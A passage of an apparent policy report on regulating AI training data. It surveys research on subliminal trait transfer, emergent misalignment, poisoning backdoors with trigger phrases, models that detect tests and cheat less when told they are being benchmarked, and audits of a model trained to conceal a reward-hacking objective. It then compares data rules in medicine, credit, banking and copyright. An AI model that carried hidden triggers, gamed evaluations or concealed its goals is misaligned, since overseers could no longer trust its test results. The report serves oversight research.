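- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference for one thing can increase a student's preference for something else. A test for the teacher's own trait can miss this.
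- *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through the scores that a judge model gives during reinforcement learning. The student then never trains on any text that the judge wrote.

Most of this work concerns harmless preferences, so it is weak evidence about dangerous ones. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. In its experiment, student models wrote their own answers and a misaligned teacher guided their training. Another model first removed visibly misaligned or incoherent answers, which made up 15% to 20% of the total. After training, the three students gave misaligned answers 33.8% to 39.6% of the time with this filter and 34.4% to 39.3% of the time without it.

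Fine-tuning on good human writing can also cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from a public website and found broad misalignment. The lowest-voted answers caused more of it, so quality did matter. The reason may be that any narrow fine-tuning can erode a model's earlier safety training, in which case the chemistry answers are not the real cause.

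If the training data passes its checks but the model shows a serious fault, a regulator should block the release. It could then ask which model generated the data, a detail China's GB/T 45652 already requires developers to record, and test that model too. The provenance record is more useful here than the data's content, because data generated by a misaligned model is suspect even if every line looks harmless.

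### Only the model passes

Data poisoning can cause a fault that ordinary model tests miss. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by Anthropic, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing planted documents. At every size, 100 planted documents were too few, but about 250 were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase while behaving normally otherwise.

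The result was surprising because researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

A data check could also easily miss poisoned documents. If the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model came in documents of 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million would be poisoned. Under China's national standard, a 4,000-item sample would then have about a 0.4% chance of including one. The data would reliably fail the check only if someone searched all of it and recognised what was wrong.

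Gibberish is a mild harm, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. In a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the planted behaviour. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

A model can develop a trigger that nobody planted. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who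 was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Real datasets are mixtures, so accidental triggers may well be more common than sabotage. If a regulator finds bad data in the training set of a model that passes its tests, it could require the developer to remove the data and retrain. If retraining would cost too much for the risk involved, evaluators could at least test the model on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

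### Models that suspect a test

A good test result is also less reassuring if the model may have behaved differently because it was being tested. Recent models are increasingly able to recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level in a few months. Monitoring models after release may be getting harder too. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

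A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

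*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These findings come from one task, and peralice calls them tentative.

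A dishonest developer can hide part of a dataset, but the dataset does not change when someone inspects it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to the internal workings of models instead. This access would let them detect when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so, and test how it behaves without that suspicion.

### Harms that exist whatever the model does

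Some data does harm before anyone trains a model on it, or even if nobody ever does:

- Privacy. If a company collects patients' records without consent or another legal basis, it has already intruded on them. Its staff can read the records, and a thief can copy them. South Korea's second check of public datasets for personal information would make sense even if no model ever repeated a name.
- Theft. A company that trains on a stolen customer database still has the stolen database. The owner loses control of it at the moment of copying, and a harmless model does not restore that control.
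- Abuse imagery. A photograph of child sexual abuse records a crime against a real child, and possessing or sharing it is itself a crime in most countries. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to pictures for training image generators, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of this kind.

In all these cases, a model test can reveal an additional harm, such as a chatbot reciting a patient's record, but the developer is still responsible even if the test finds nothing. A regulator should act on the data by ordering its deletion and, for abuse imagery, involving the police. Inspectors can look for known abuse images by comparing files with a list of fingerprints, so that nobody has to view them.

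Insecure code, poor chemistry answers and planted gibberish do little harm while they sit in a file, so a rule against them makes sense only if it leads to better models.

### Whether behaviour is all that matters

When data is harmful only through a model, there is a strong case for testing the model rather than the data. People use the finished model, and its behavior affects them. The same dataset can also produce very different models, depending on the base model, the fine-tuning method and when training stops. Developers also need some bad examples, such as the rejected answers in preference data. A ban on data that looks bad would prevent some harmless training, and it would still miss data that looks harmless, such as the numbers that passed on a love of cats to a model trained on them.

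In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's faults can be predicted from its fine-tuning data. They wrote more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models and 32 datasets, about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then fine-tuned the models and measured the faults with multiple-choice questions.

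Leading AI models scored about as well as guessing, which would get 50%, when they read 100 training examples and answered a set of questions directly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. The researchers' own system scored 69.7%. In it, an AI agent searched the whole dataset for harmful patterns, and a simple statistical model combined the agent's findings with how common the fault was in general and how often the target model had shown it before fine-tuning.

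The system's 69.7% accuracy is useful but too low to justify a ban. About 22% of the combinations in the test set produced the fault. If that accuracy held for both harmful and harmless combinations, then in 1,000 cases the system would catch about 153 of the 220 real faults and raise about 236 false alarms, so most of the combinations a regulator banned on this basis would be harmless.

The best argument for checking the data anyway is that behaviour tests cover very little of what a model may encounter. UK AISI acknowledges that it tests only a limited number of scenarios. Tests are much less likely to catch behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possible triggers, and a million random tests would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including the right one.

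A dataset is finite, so software can search all of it for an odd phrase that keeps recurring, but nobody can try every prompt on a model. For faults of this kind, it seems sensible to decide whether a developer may release a model based on its behaviour, and to give evaluators the data so that they know what to test.

### Auditing a model with its training data

An Anthropic experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how useful this access is. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their flaws. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. One was that recipes score better with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. They then trained the model to conceal all this.

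Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and failed.

Four teams are too few to measure how much the access helped. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which mattered more. The data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that described the false beliefs in plain words. A search for "reward model" would have turned up strong clues, whereas the lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats contain none.

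In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment without giving anyone the training data. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

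The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools for reading the model's internal activity did less well overall. Testers with no special access can therefore achieve more than the fourth team's failure suggests, but even the best method missed the fault in 42% of attempts on models deliberately made faulty.

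The investigator did much better on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions than on those that had learned it from example conversations. Another reason not to generalise from the Anthropic experiment is that its model had also learned from descriptions.

*Diff Mining* describes an intermediate method for evaluators who have the original model but not the training data. The method compares the model's probabilities for each possible next token before and after fine-tuning. On the Anthropic model, the tokens that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the false beliefs. Evaluators could search for such words once a developer gave them access to the dataset.

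### Screening data with persona vectors

A model can also help check data before anyone trains it on that data. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed doing this with persona vectors, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a trait such as sycophancy corresponds to a direction in those numbers. Software can find the direction from a written description of the trait by prompting the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and taking the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

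To screen a dataset, the inspector compares its answers with the answers the model would have given to the same questions:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,\hat{y}_i)\right]\cdot v$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is the answer in the dataset and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's own answer. The function *a* gives the average activations for an answer, *v* is the persona vector scaled to length 1, and *n* is the number of questions. Suppose the dataset's answers average 2.1 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own average 0.6. The difference of 1.5 suggests that training on this data may make the model more sycophantic. The inspector can also score each example separately and remove the highest-scoring ones.

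This method can find a pattern that a reader would overlook, and it needs no training run. It does need access to a model, preferably the one the developer intends to train, but an inspector might be able to start with an early copy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in Olmo 3's pretraining could still steer the finished model.

The main weakness of screening training data for traits is that the inspector has to choose the traits in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) notes that the method therefore cannot flag a fault nobody has thought of. The paper screened two collections of text that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. Of the eight traits checked, only sycophancy differed consistently between the collections, and even that was hard to interpret as a sign of the misalignment being studied. *Concept Influence*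 (2026) describes a related technique that ranks training examples by their influence on a trait, then checks the ranking by removing examples and retraining.

Screening training data may not improve the model, even when it finds bad examples. Chen, Lee and colleagues used their forecasting system to help a classifier choose examples to remove, and this method caught some that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. When they applied it to UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, models trained on the filtered data usually did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, but an audit of longer conversations showed little benefit. A regulator who only screened the data would have missed these limits.

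### Test questions in the training data

A developer can make a model test almost worthless by training on its questions, even by accident. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four publicly available base models, meaning models with little or no training after pretraining. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from a public test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with the official answer, neither of which was in the prompt.

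ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a popular coding test. It even copied a spelling mistake, "examble", from one of the originals. That is very strong evidence that the test was in its training data. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 tests, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Model | Original average | Average after marking leaked questions wrong |
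|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first to last, and its original lead is no longer believable. The drop does not prove that it is the weakest of the four, since it might have solved some of the leaked problems even without the leak. With 96.3% of HumanEval marked wrong, it could not score above 3.7% on that test however good it was.

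The same researchers found signs of leaks from later stages of training. They asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, to list its instructions for tasks in a test of AI agents. In 34 of 66 tasks, the list seemed to include rules that appeared only in the hidden grading program. In a music task, for example, it gave the permitted range of each of four voices. A model might guess these ranges from music theory, so the comparison with an older model is more convincing. Lists from Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, seemed to include hidden rules in only six tasks.

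A regulator with access to the dataset could search it directly for test questions instead of trying to get the model to recite them. The search would also find questions that the model had seen but did not recite. However, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that deleting the original questions can leave behind paraphrases, partial solutions and online discussions, which can still lead a model to the right answer.

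The search matters for safety tests as much as for coding tests, because a model that has memorised the approved answers may pass without being safe. Regulators can reduce the risk by writing new questions and keeping them secret. They would then have to run the search themselves, on the developer's premises or in another secure setting, because a developer that received the questions could train on them.

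## Data rules in medicine and finance

Regulators in medicine and finance have for decades inspected data separately from the products that depend on it. Drug regulators have caught unreliable trial data and suspended hundreds of medicines because of it. Banking supervisors have had much less success. In 2023, only two of 31 major banks fully met a standard for risk data that they were supposed to meet by 2016.

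### Trial data and the medicines that rely on it

A company that wants to sell a generic medicine has to show that it is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it releases the same amount of active substance in the body. The company usually pays a contract research organisation to give both medicines to volunteers and measure the drug in their blood, and inspectors can reject this data without testing the medicine itself.

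The European Medicines Agency (EMA) usually inspects a trial after it has finished, when the company applies to sell the drug. The agency sends at least two inspectors from different countries, according to *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature* (Terré, Becker and colleagues, 2025). Some inspections are routine, and others follow a suspicion about the application. National agencies also carry out their own inspections.

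One of these, by the French agency, led to the first of two large cases. Its inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, India, had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms for at least five years. Bioequivalence depends on blood levels, not electrocardiograms, but according to EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015), so many staff had taken part for so long that EMA doubted the site's data in general. EMA recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines. About 300 others stayed on the market because their makers had enough evidence from elsewhere. The European Commission made the decision binding on 16 July 2015.

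The second case began when Spain's medicines agency reported problems at Synapse Labs in Pune, India. Inspectors had found irregular study data, poor documentation and inadequate computer systems. EMA reviewed more than 400 medicines and found enough other evidence for only about 35, according to its *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023). Its committee recommended suspending almost 400 (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *EMA committee recommends suspension of almost 400 medicines owing to flawed studies*). Some companies requested a second review, which spared one more medicine from suspension. The binding decision came on 24 May 2024 (EMA, *Synapse*, 2024).

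EMA found no evidence in either case that the medicines had harmed anyone or failed to work. This is limited reassurance, because a doctor whose patient's blood pressure stays slightly too high is unlikely to suspect the generic. EMA suspended the medicines because nobody had reliable evidence that they matched the originals, and a company could get a suspension lifted by supplying that evidence. A national authority could keep a medicine available in the meantime if patients in its country had no good alternative. In the Synapse case, the authority could postpone the suspension for up to two years, but the company had to submit new data within one year.

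Inspection findings often don't reach other people who use the same data. Terré and colleagues read 285 EMA reports on drugs that the agency had refused or whose makers had withdrawn their applications. Of these, 57 mentioned an inspection, and 28 of those described findings that made at least some of the data unreliable. Only one of the 61 journal articles from the inspected studies addressed the findings, and the researchers found no corrections or retractions that did. Half of the articles based on doubtful data had been cited at least 135 times.

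The sample was deliberately limited to failed applications, so it can't show how common bad trial data is, but it does show that scientists can go on using a dataset that a regulator has rejected. A developer who trains a medical model on published research could easily include results that EMA refused to accept.

### How the FDA detects fabricated data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had similar trouble with contractors. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) lists six contractors that the agency has warned drug companies about since 2011, including Synapse, and explains how reviewers spot suspicious results. Ren is an FDA official but presents personal views in the paper.

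In one study, a laboratory gave a generic and the original drug to two groups of volunteers a week apart. The peak level of the drug in the blood was nearly three times as high with the generic as with the original in the first group, but only about a third as high in the second. A real medicine is very unlikely to behave like this, so reviewers suspected that someone had swapped samples. They also found pairs of volunteers whose blood levels rose and fell almost identically. Inspectors later found a laboratory notebook that listed such pairs.

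Reviewers then compared the laboratory's other studies with studies of the same drugs done elsewhere. Some products had failed at another site with many volunteers but passed at this one with fewer. In a separate case, nearly identical measurements appeared in applications from two companies. Neither company could have noticed this, because neither had the other's data.

The FDA applied this kind of analysis to two Indian contractors, Panexcell and Synchron, and in September 2021 it rejected all the study data they had ever submitted. *Impact Assessment of FDA's Data Integrity Notifications to Sponsors* (Tampal, 2023) describes the drug companies' objections. Some pointed out that earlier FDA inspections and outside auditors had found no problems. The agency replied that a clean inspection means little when someone is deliberately manipulating data, and that its own analysts had found anomalies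 in the same applications the auditors had cleared. Others offered to have the stored blood samples retested, but the FDA refused because it could not trust the samples either.

The drugs kept their approval, but the FDA changed their rating to "BX", which means pharmacists should not automatically substitute them for the brand-name version. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* puts the number of downgraded applications between 100 and 200. Tampal reports no drug shortages and no significant signs of harm to patients by early 2023. Many of the generics lost market share, and companies withdrew a substantial number of applications, either for business reasons or because the product was not bioequivalent. Tampal does not say how many fell into each group, but at least some of the bad data seems to have hidden a faulty product.

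The FDA (2025) concluded that Raptim Research, the most recent case on Ren's list, had falsified laboratory data. Companies that had relied on Raptim's studies had 30 days to choose between repeating them elsewhere and withdrawing the drug. The FDA named Raptim but could not reveal which medicines were affected, because a company's choice of contractor is confidential. A patient can look up whether a drug has a BX rating, but many drugs have that rating for other reasons.

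### Permits and labels for European health records

The EU's European Health Data Space Regulation governs access to patients' records, genetic data, trial results and other health data. It requires hospitals, companies and other holders to make this data available for approved purposes, even if it contains trade secrets. The smallest companies are exempt. Training and testing AI systems is an approved purpose if it forms part of research that benefits patients or the health system.

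A developer applies to a national health data access body, naming the people who will use the data, the purpose and the safeguards. The body checks that the purpose is allowed, that the developer needs all the data requested, and that the people are qualified. It supplies anonymised data unless the developer shows that anonymised data would not be enough. The data stays in a secure computing environment. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more.

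Getting the data could take eight months. The access body has three months to decide, the holder then has three months to hand over the data, and the body has two more to prepare it. If the body extends both of the first two deadlines, the total rises to 14 months.

The permit limits what its holder does with the data, regardless of the resulting product. For example, nobody may use the data to set insurance premiums, decide on job offers or target advertising. An access body can cancel a permit and exclude the user for up to five years. Fines for the worst breaches, which include trying to identify patients, can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Users must also publish their results, which may contain only anonymous data. A model trained on patients' records may not count as anonymous, since it may have memorised some of them.

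The regulation also creates a data quality and utility label. It covers how well the holder has documented a dataset, how complete and accurate it is, which people and years it includes, how the holder manages quality and looks for bias, and how quickly users can get access. The label is mandatory for datasets collected with public money and optional for others. The holder fills it in but must give the access body enough documentation to check it, and the body can revoke the label if the dataset does not meet the requirements. The label is therefore stronger than one on Hugging Face, which nobody has a duty to check.

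None of this has produced measurable results yet, because most of the rules have not started to apply:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | Countries must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have set the label's specifications |
| 26 March 2029 | The rules on permits and labels apply to most health data |
| 26 March 2031 | They extend to genetic data, clinical trials and some other categories |

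The preparations are well under way. Europalov's *Det europeiske helsedataområdet* (2026) records that in September 2026 the Commission adopted rules on the minimum description that holders must give of each dataset and check every year. That month it also consulted on draft rules for sharing data across borders, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). CORDIS's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured* describes an EU project to develop the label. By June 2025 the project had agreed on measures and thresholds, finished a small pilot and begun a larger one.

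Finland has had a similar system since 2019, which gives some idea of what to expect. A central agency, Findata, issues permits for data that comes from several organisations. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* cites a 2021 survey of 430 doctors, in which 79% said that getting a permit had become more complex and 55% said that the law had delayed research. Annoyed doctors may have been more likely to answer, and the agency was still new. But Finland has since loosened the system. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the secondary use of health and social data*, researchers have been able since 2026 to apply either once to Findata or separately to each organisation.

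### Training data for medical AI devices

The FDA approves or clears medical devices that use AI, but not the datasets used to train the AI. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers describe where their training data came from, which patients it represents, how experts labelled it, and how it was kept separate from the data used to test the device. These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA considers the answers as part of its decision on the device. A second manufacturer that trained on the same dataset would be expected to describe it again.

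A dataset could in principle get its own approval through the FDA's programme for medical device development tools. Once the agency has qualified a tool for a stated purpose, any manufacturer can use it for that purpose without justifying it again. The FDA does not appear to have qualified a training dataset. FDA researchers and outside pathologists described a possible candidate, built from images of breast tumours, in *A Pathologist-Annotated Dataset for Validating Artificial Intelligence* (2021). However, they intended it for testing AI devices, not training them, and a test set is easier to approve because its purpose is narrow.

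### Credit files

In the United States, companies called credit bureaus keep a file on almost every adult who borrows money. Other companies, and sometimes the bureaus themselves, use these files to calculate credit scores. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates the files. A consumer can dispute a false record of a missed payment, but cannot use the same procedure to argue that the scoring formula gives missed payments too much weight.

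A credit bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. If a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. It must contact the lender that supplied the information, which must also investigate. The bureau must then correct or delete anything that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforce the law, but consumers do much of the checking.

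The FTC measured the accuracy of credit files for its December 2012 report to Congress. A coach helped 1,001 people review their credit reports from the three national bureaus and dispute any errors that might affect their scores.

| Result | Share of the 1,001 people |
|---|---|
| Disputed at least one possibly important error | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 21% |
| Saw a credit score change | 13% |
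| Moved into a better category of credit risk | 5% |

A changed report does not prove there was an error, because bureaus must also delete correct entries they cannot verify. But people have little reason to dispute mistakes in their favour, such as a missing debt, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 21%. The last row is the most informative for policy because it counts people who might have been paying too much for a loan.

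In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded. About 70% still thought at least some of the disputed information was wrong, and half of that group planned to drop their disputes.

Later evidence suggests the files still contain many errors. In 2021, *A Broken System*, from Consumer Reports, found that 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers had spotted at least one mistake. This does not show the files got worse after 2012, because people who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and the count included minor errors such as an old address. More worryingly, the CFPB reported in January 2022 that the three bureaus had provided relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints it examined from 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus blamed some of this on firms that send complaints in bulk on consumers' behalf.

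A credit bureau can break the law even if every score it sells predicts repayment well, but the Supreme Court has limited who can sue over such violations. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion had wrongly marked people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers because it compared only first and last names. It had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case, and those people could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because a misleading alert that nobody outside the company had seen was not a concrete injury. People whose data is wrongly included in a training dataset might face the same obstacle in federal court, although a government agency would not.

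### Risk data at the largest banks

During the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose if another firm failed, because the information was scattered across departments and incompatible computer systems. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, responded with a set of principles called BCBS 239.

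The Basel Committee's 2013 principles cover the data that banks use to measure and report their risks. A bank should be able to produce accurate and complete figures, mostly by automated means, quickly enough to be useful in a crisis. Its board is responsible for ensuring this. Eleven principles apply to banks and three to their supervisors, who check compliance and decide how to respond to failures. The largest banks at the time had until January 2016 to comply.

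The Basel Committee's progress report of November 2023 found that only two of the 31 banks it assessed fully complied with all the principles, though many of the others largely complied with most of them. No principle had been fully implemented at every bank. The report attributed the shortfalls to old and fragmented computer systems and to boards that had given the work too little attention.

A supervisor can punish a bank for poor data before the data causes a loss. In October 2020 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined Citigroup's main bank $400 million, partly for weak data governance. By July 2024 the bank still had not fixed its data problems, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve fined the group about $136 million more for fixing them too slowly.

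This is probably the most discouraging precedent for rules on AI training data. The banks had created many of the records themselves, had three years to prepare, and dealt with supervisors who could visit at any time. A developer tracing billions of web documents to their sources would have a harder job.

### LIBOR and false inputs

LIBOR was an interest rate used in loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each bank in a group stated the rate at which it believed it could borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of these rates and published the average of the rest.

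This calculation did not prevent manipulation. Suppose eight banks submitted 2.00%, 2.01%, 2.02%, 2.03%, 2.04%, 2.05%, 2.06% and 2.10%. The middle four average 2.035%. If the bank that submitted 2.02% had submitted 2.07% instead, its submission would have been discarded, but the middle four would have become 2.03%, 2.04%, 2.05% and 2.06%, which average 2.045%. On contracts of $10 billion, a rise of 0.01 percentage points is worth $250,000 over three months.

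Traders at several banks asked colleagues to adjust their submissions for this reason. Some banks also submitted low rates during the financial crisis to avoid looking weak. British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million in June 2012, and many more fines followed. Regulators then turned to the inputs, because nothing was wrong with the formula. From April 2013, banks needed authorisation to submit rates in the UK, and a knowingly false submission became a crime whether or not it moved the published rate.

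The EU's Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires the data behind a benchmark to accurately represent the market it measures. Administrators should use records of real transactions where these are available and suitable, and must be able to verify the data. Since January 2026 the regulation has exempted most minor benchmarks.

Banks' LIBOR submissions often contained very little to verify. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in July 2017 that the dozen or so banks behind one of the rates had made only 15 relevant transactions in all of 2016. The banks based their other submissions on judgment. Regulators eventually gave up policing those judgments and moved the market to rates based on actual trades. Banks made their last daily submissions for dollar LIBOR in June 2023. Its replacement, SOFR, is based on more than a trillion dollars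 of overnight loans a day.

It is also hard to prove that a judgment is false. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders, Tom Hayes and Carlo Palombo, for rigging LIBOR and a similar European rate. The trial judges had told the juries, in effect, that a submission influenced by a bank's trading interests could not be a genuine estimate. The Supreme Court held that the juries should have decided whether the submissions were genuine. The same difficulty arises with preference data for AI, since an annotator who chose the worse answer can always say it seemed better at the time.

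### Which of these conditions AI training data meets

These regimes regulate data used for different purposes. Trial data is evidence about a medicine, so changing the data does not change the medicine. The closest equivalent in AI is the result of a safety test, and the drug regulators' usual remedy was a new, trustworthy test. The GVK and Synapse cases therefore support inspecting how developers evaluate models more than inspecting what they train on. LIBOR submissions and credit files are more like training data because they help determine an outcome, such as a benchmark rate or a lending decision.

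The regimes also had four advantages. Someone identifiable held the data, everyone knew what it was for, inspectors could compare it with original records, and somebody was in a position to dispute an entry. AI training data has some of these advantages, depending on the type:

| Condition | Web text for pretraining | Data for a specialised medical model | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable holder | The developer, though the authors are often unknown | Yes, usually a hospital or company | Yes, the developer or a vendor |
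| Known purpose | No, the model may do almost anything | Yes | Partly |
| Original records | The web page, if it still exists | Yes, such as a patient's biopsy result | Only the annotator's first choice |
| People who can dispute an entry | Many, but few know that they are in it | Patients and doctors, through the holder | Other annotators, who may simply disagree |

The first condition is the easiest to meet. When the FDA rejected the work of two contractors, the decision affected more than 100 drug applications because many companies had hired them. Many AI developers likewise buy from the same data vendors or reuse the same public datasets. A regulator that could see several developers' data might also notice when a vendor sells the same annotations twice as new work, as the FDA noticed matching results in two companies' applications.

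Original records are available for more AI data than one might expect, but they often prove only that the developer copied the source faithfully. An inspector can compare a document in a web collection with an archived copy of the page, but a match does not show that the page is true. For some documents, an inspector can also check the content against an authoritative source. Gracia's check of EU legal texts worked because the EU publishes official corrections, and a regulator could check medicine labels or safety standards in the same way.

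Disputes would work much less well for training data than for credit files. A credit bureau has to find people's files to sell reports about them, so it can also show those people what it holds. A web collection has no file for each person, and someone with a common name could search it and find text about thousands of strangers. Corrections would also have less effect. When a bureau fixes a file, the next score uses the corrected version, but a model that has already learned a false statement keeps it until the developer retrains or otherwise changes the model. A right to dispute training data would therefore need a rule about when retraining is necessary, which credit law has never needed.

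A specialised medical model is the only one of the three that comes close to meeting all four conditions. If a hospital holds chest X-rays for training software to detect pneumonia, an inspector could compare a sample of the labels with the patients' later test results, and a doctor could point out a wrong diagnosis. The European Health Data Space will cover many datasets like this from 2029, and access bodies will have to publish how many permits they refuse, how long applicants wait and how many AI products result. Those figures should give the first large-scale evidence on whether permits and quality labels work for AI training data.

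## Copyright law and licences for training data

Copyright law can also make a training dataset unlawful whatever the resulting model does. It gives rights holders control over copying, and a developer may copy a work when downloading, storing, cleaning and training on it. The finished model may contain another copy, and its output may reproduce the work. Courts have judged these steps separately and often allowed one while forbidding another.

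| Case | Getting and keeping the files | Training | The model | Its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California, June 2025 | Lawful for purchased books, unlawful for a pirated library | Lawful | Not decided | Not at issue |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California, June 2025 | Judged as part of training | Lawful, for lack of evidence of harm | Not decided | No close copying shown |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | Lawful in principle | Unlawful where the model memorised songs | Contains copies | Unlawful |
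| *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | Claim dropped | Claim dropped | Not an infringing copy | Claim dropped |
| *Kneschke v. LAION*, Hamburg, December 2025 | Lawful | Not at issue | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| *GEMA v. Suno*, Munich, July 2026 | Unlawful, because Suno bypassed a technical barrier | Unlawful | Contains copies | Unlawful |

### Two American rulings on pirated books

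American developers rely on fair use. To decide whether copying is fair, a court considers its purpose, the kind of work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use because Anthropic used them to build a model that produces different text. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup found lawful because it only replaced each paper copy with a digital one. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the more than seven million copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries and kept as a permanent general collection, including books it had decided not to train on.

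JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises this as permission to use purchased books but not pirated ones. More exactly, Anthropic was liable for the pirated library itself, whether or not it trained on a given book.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a different view of piracy. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria treated the downloading as a step towards training, which had a lawful purpose. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued it had almost no evidence of harm to their sales.

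Chhabria warned that other authors might win with better evidence. He reasoned that a model can produce endless competing books and reduce demand for the books it was trained on, even if it never copies a sentence. Alsup had dismissed the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

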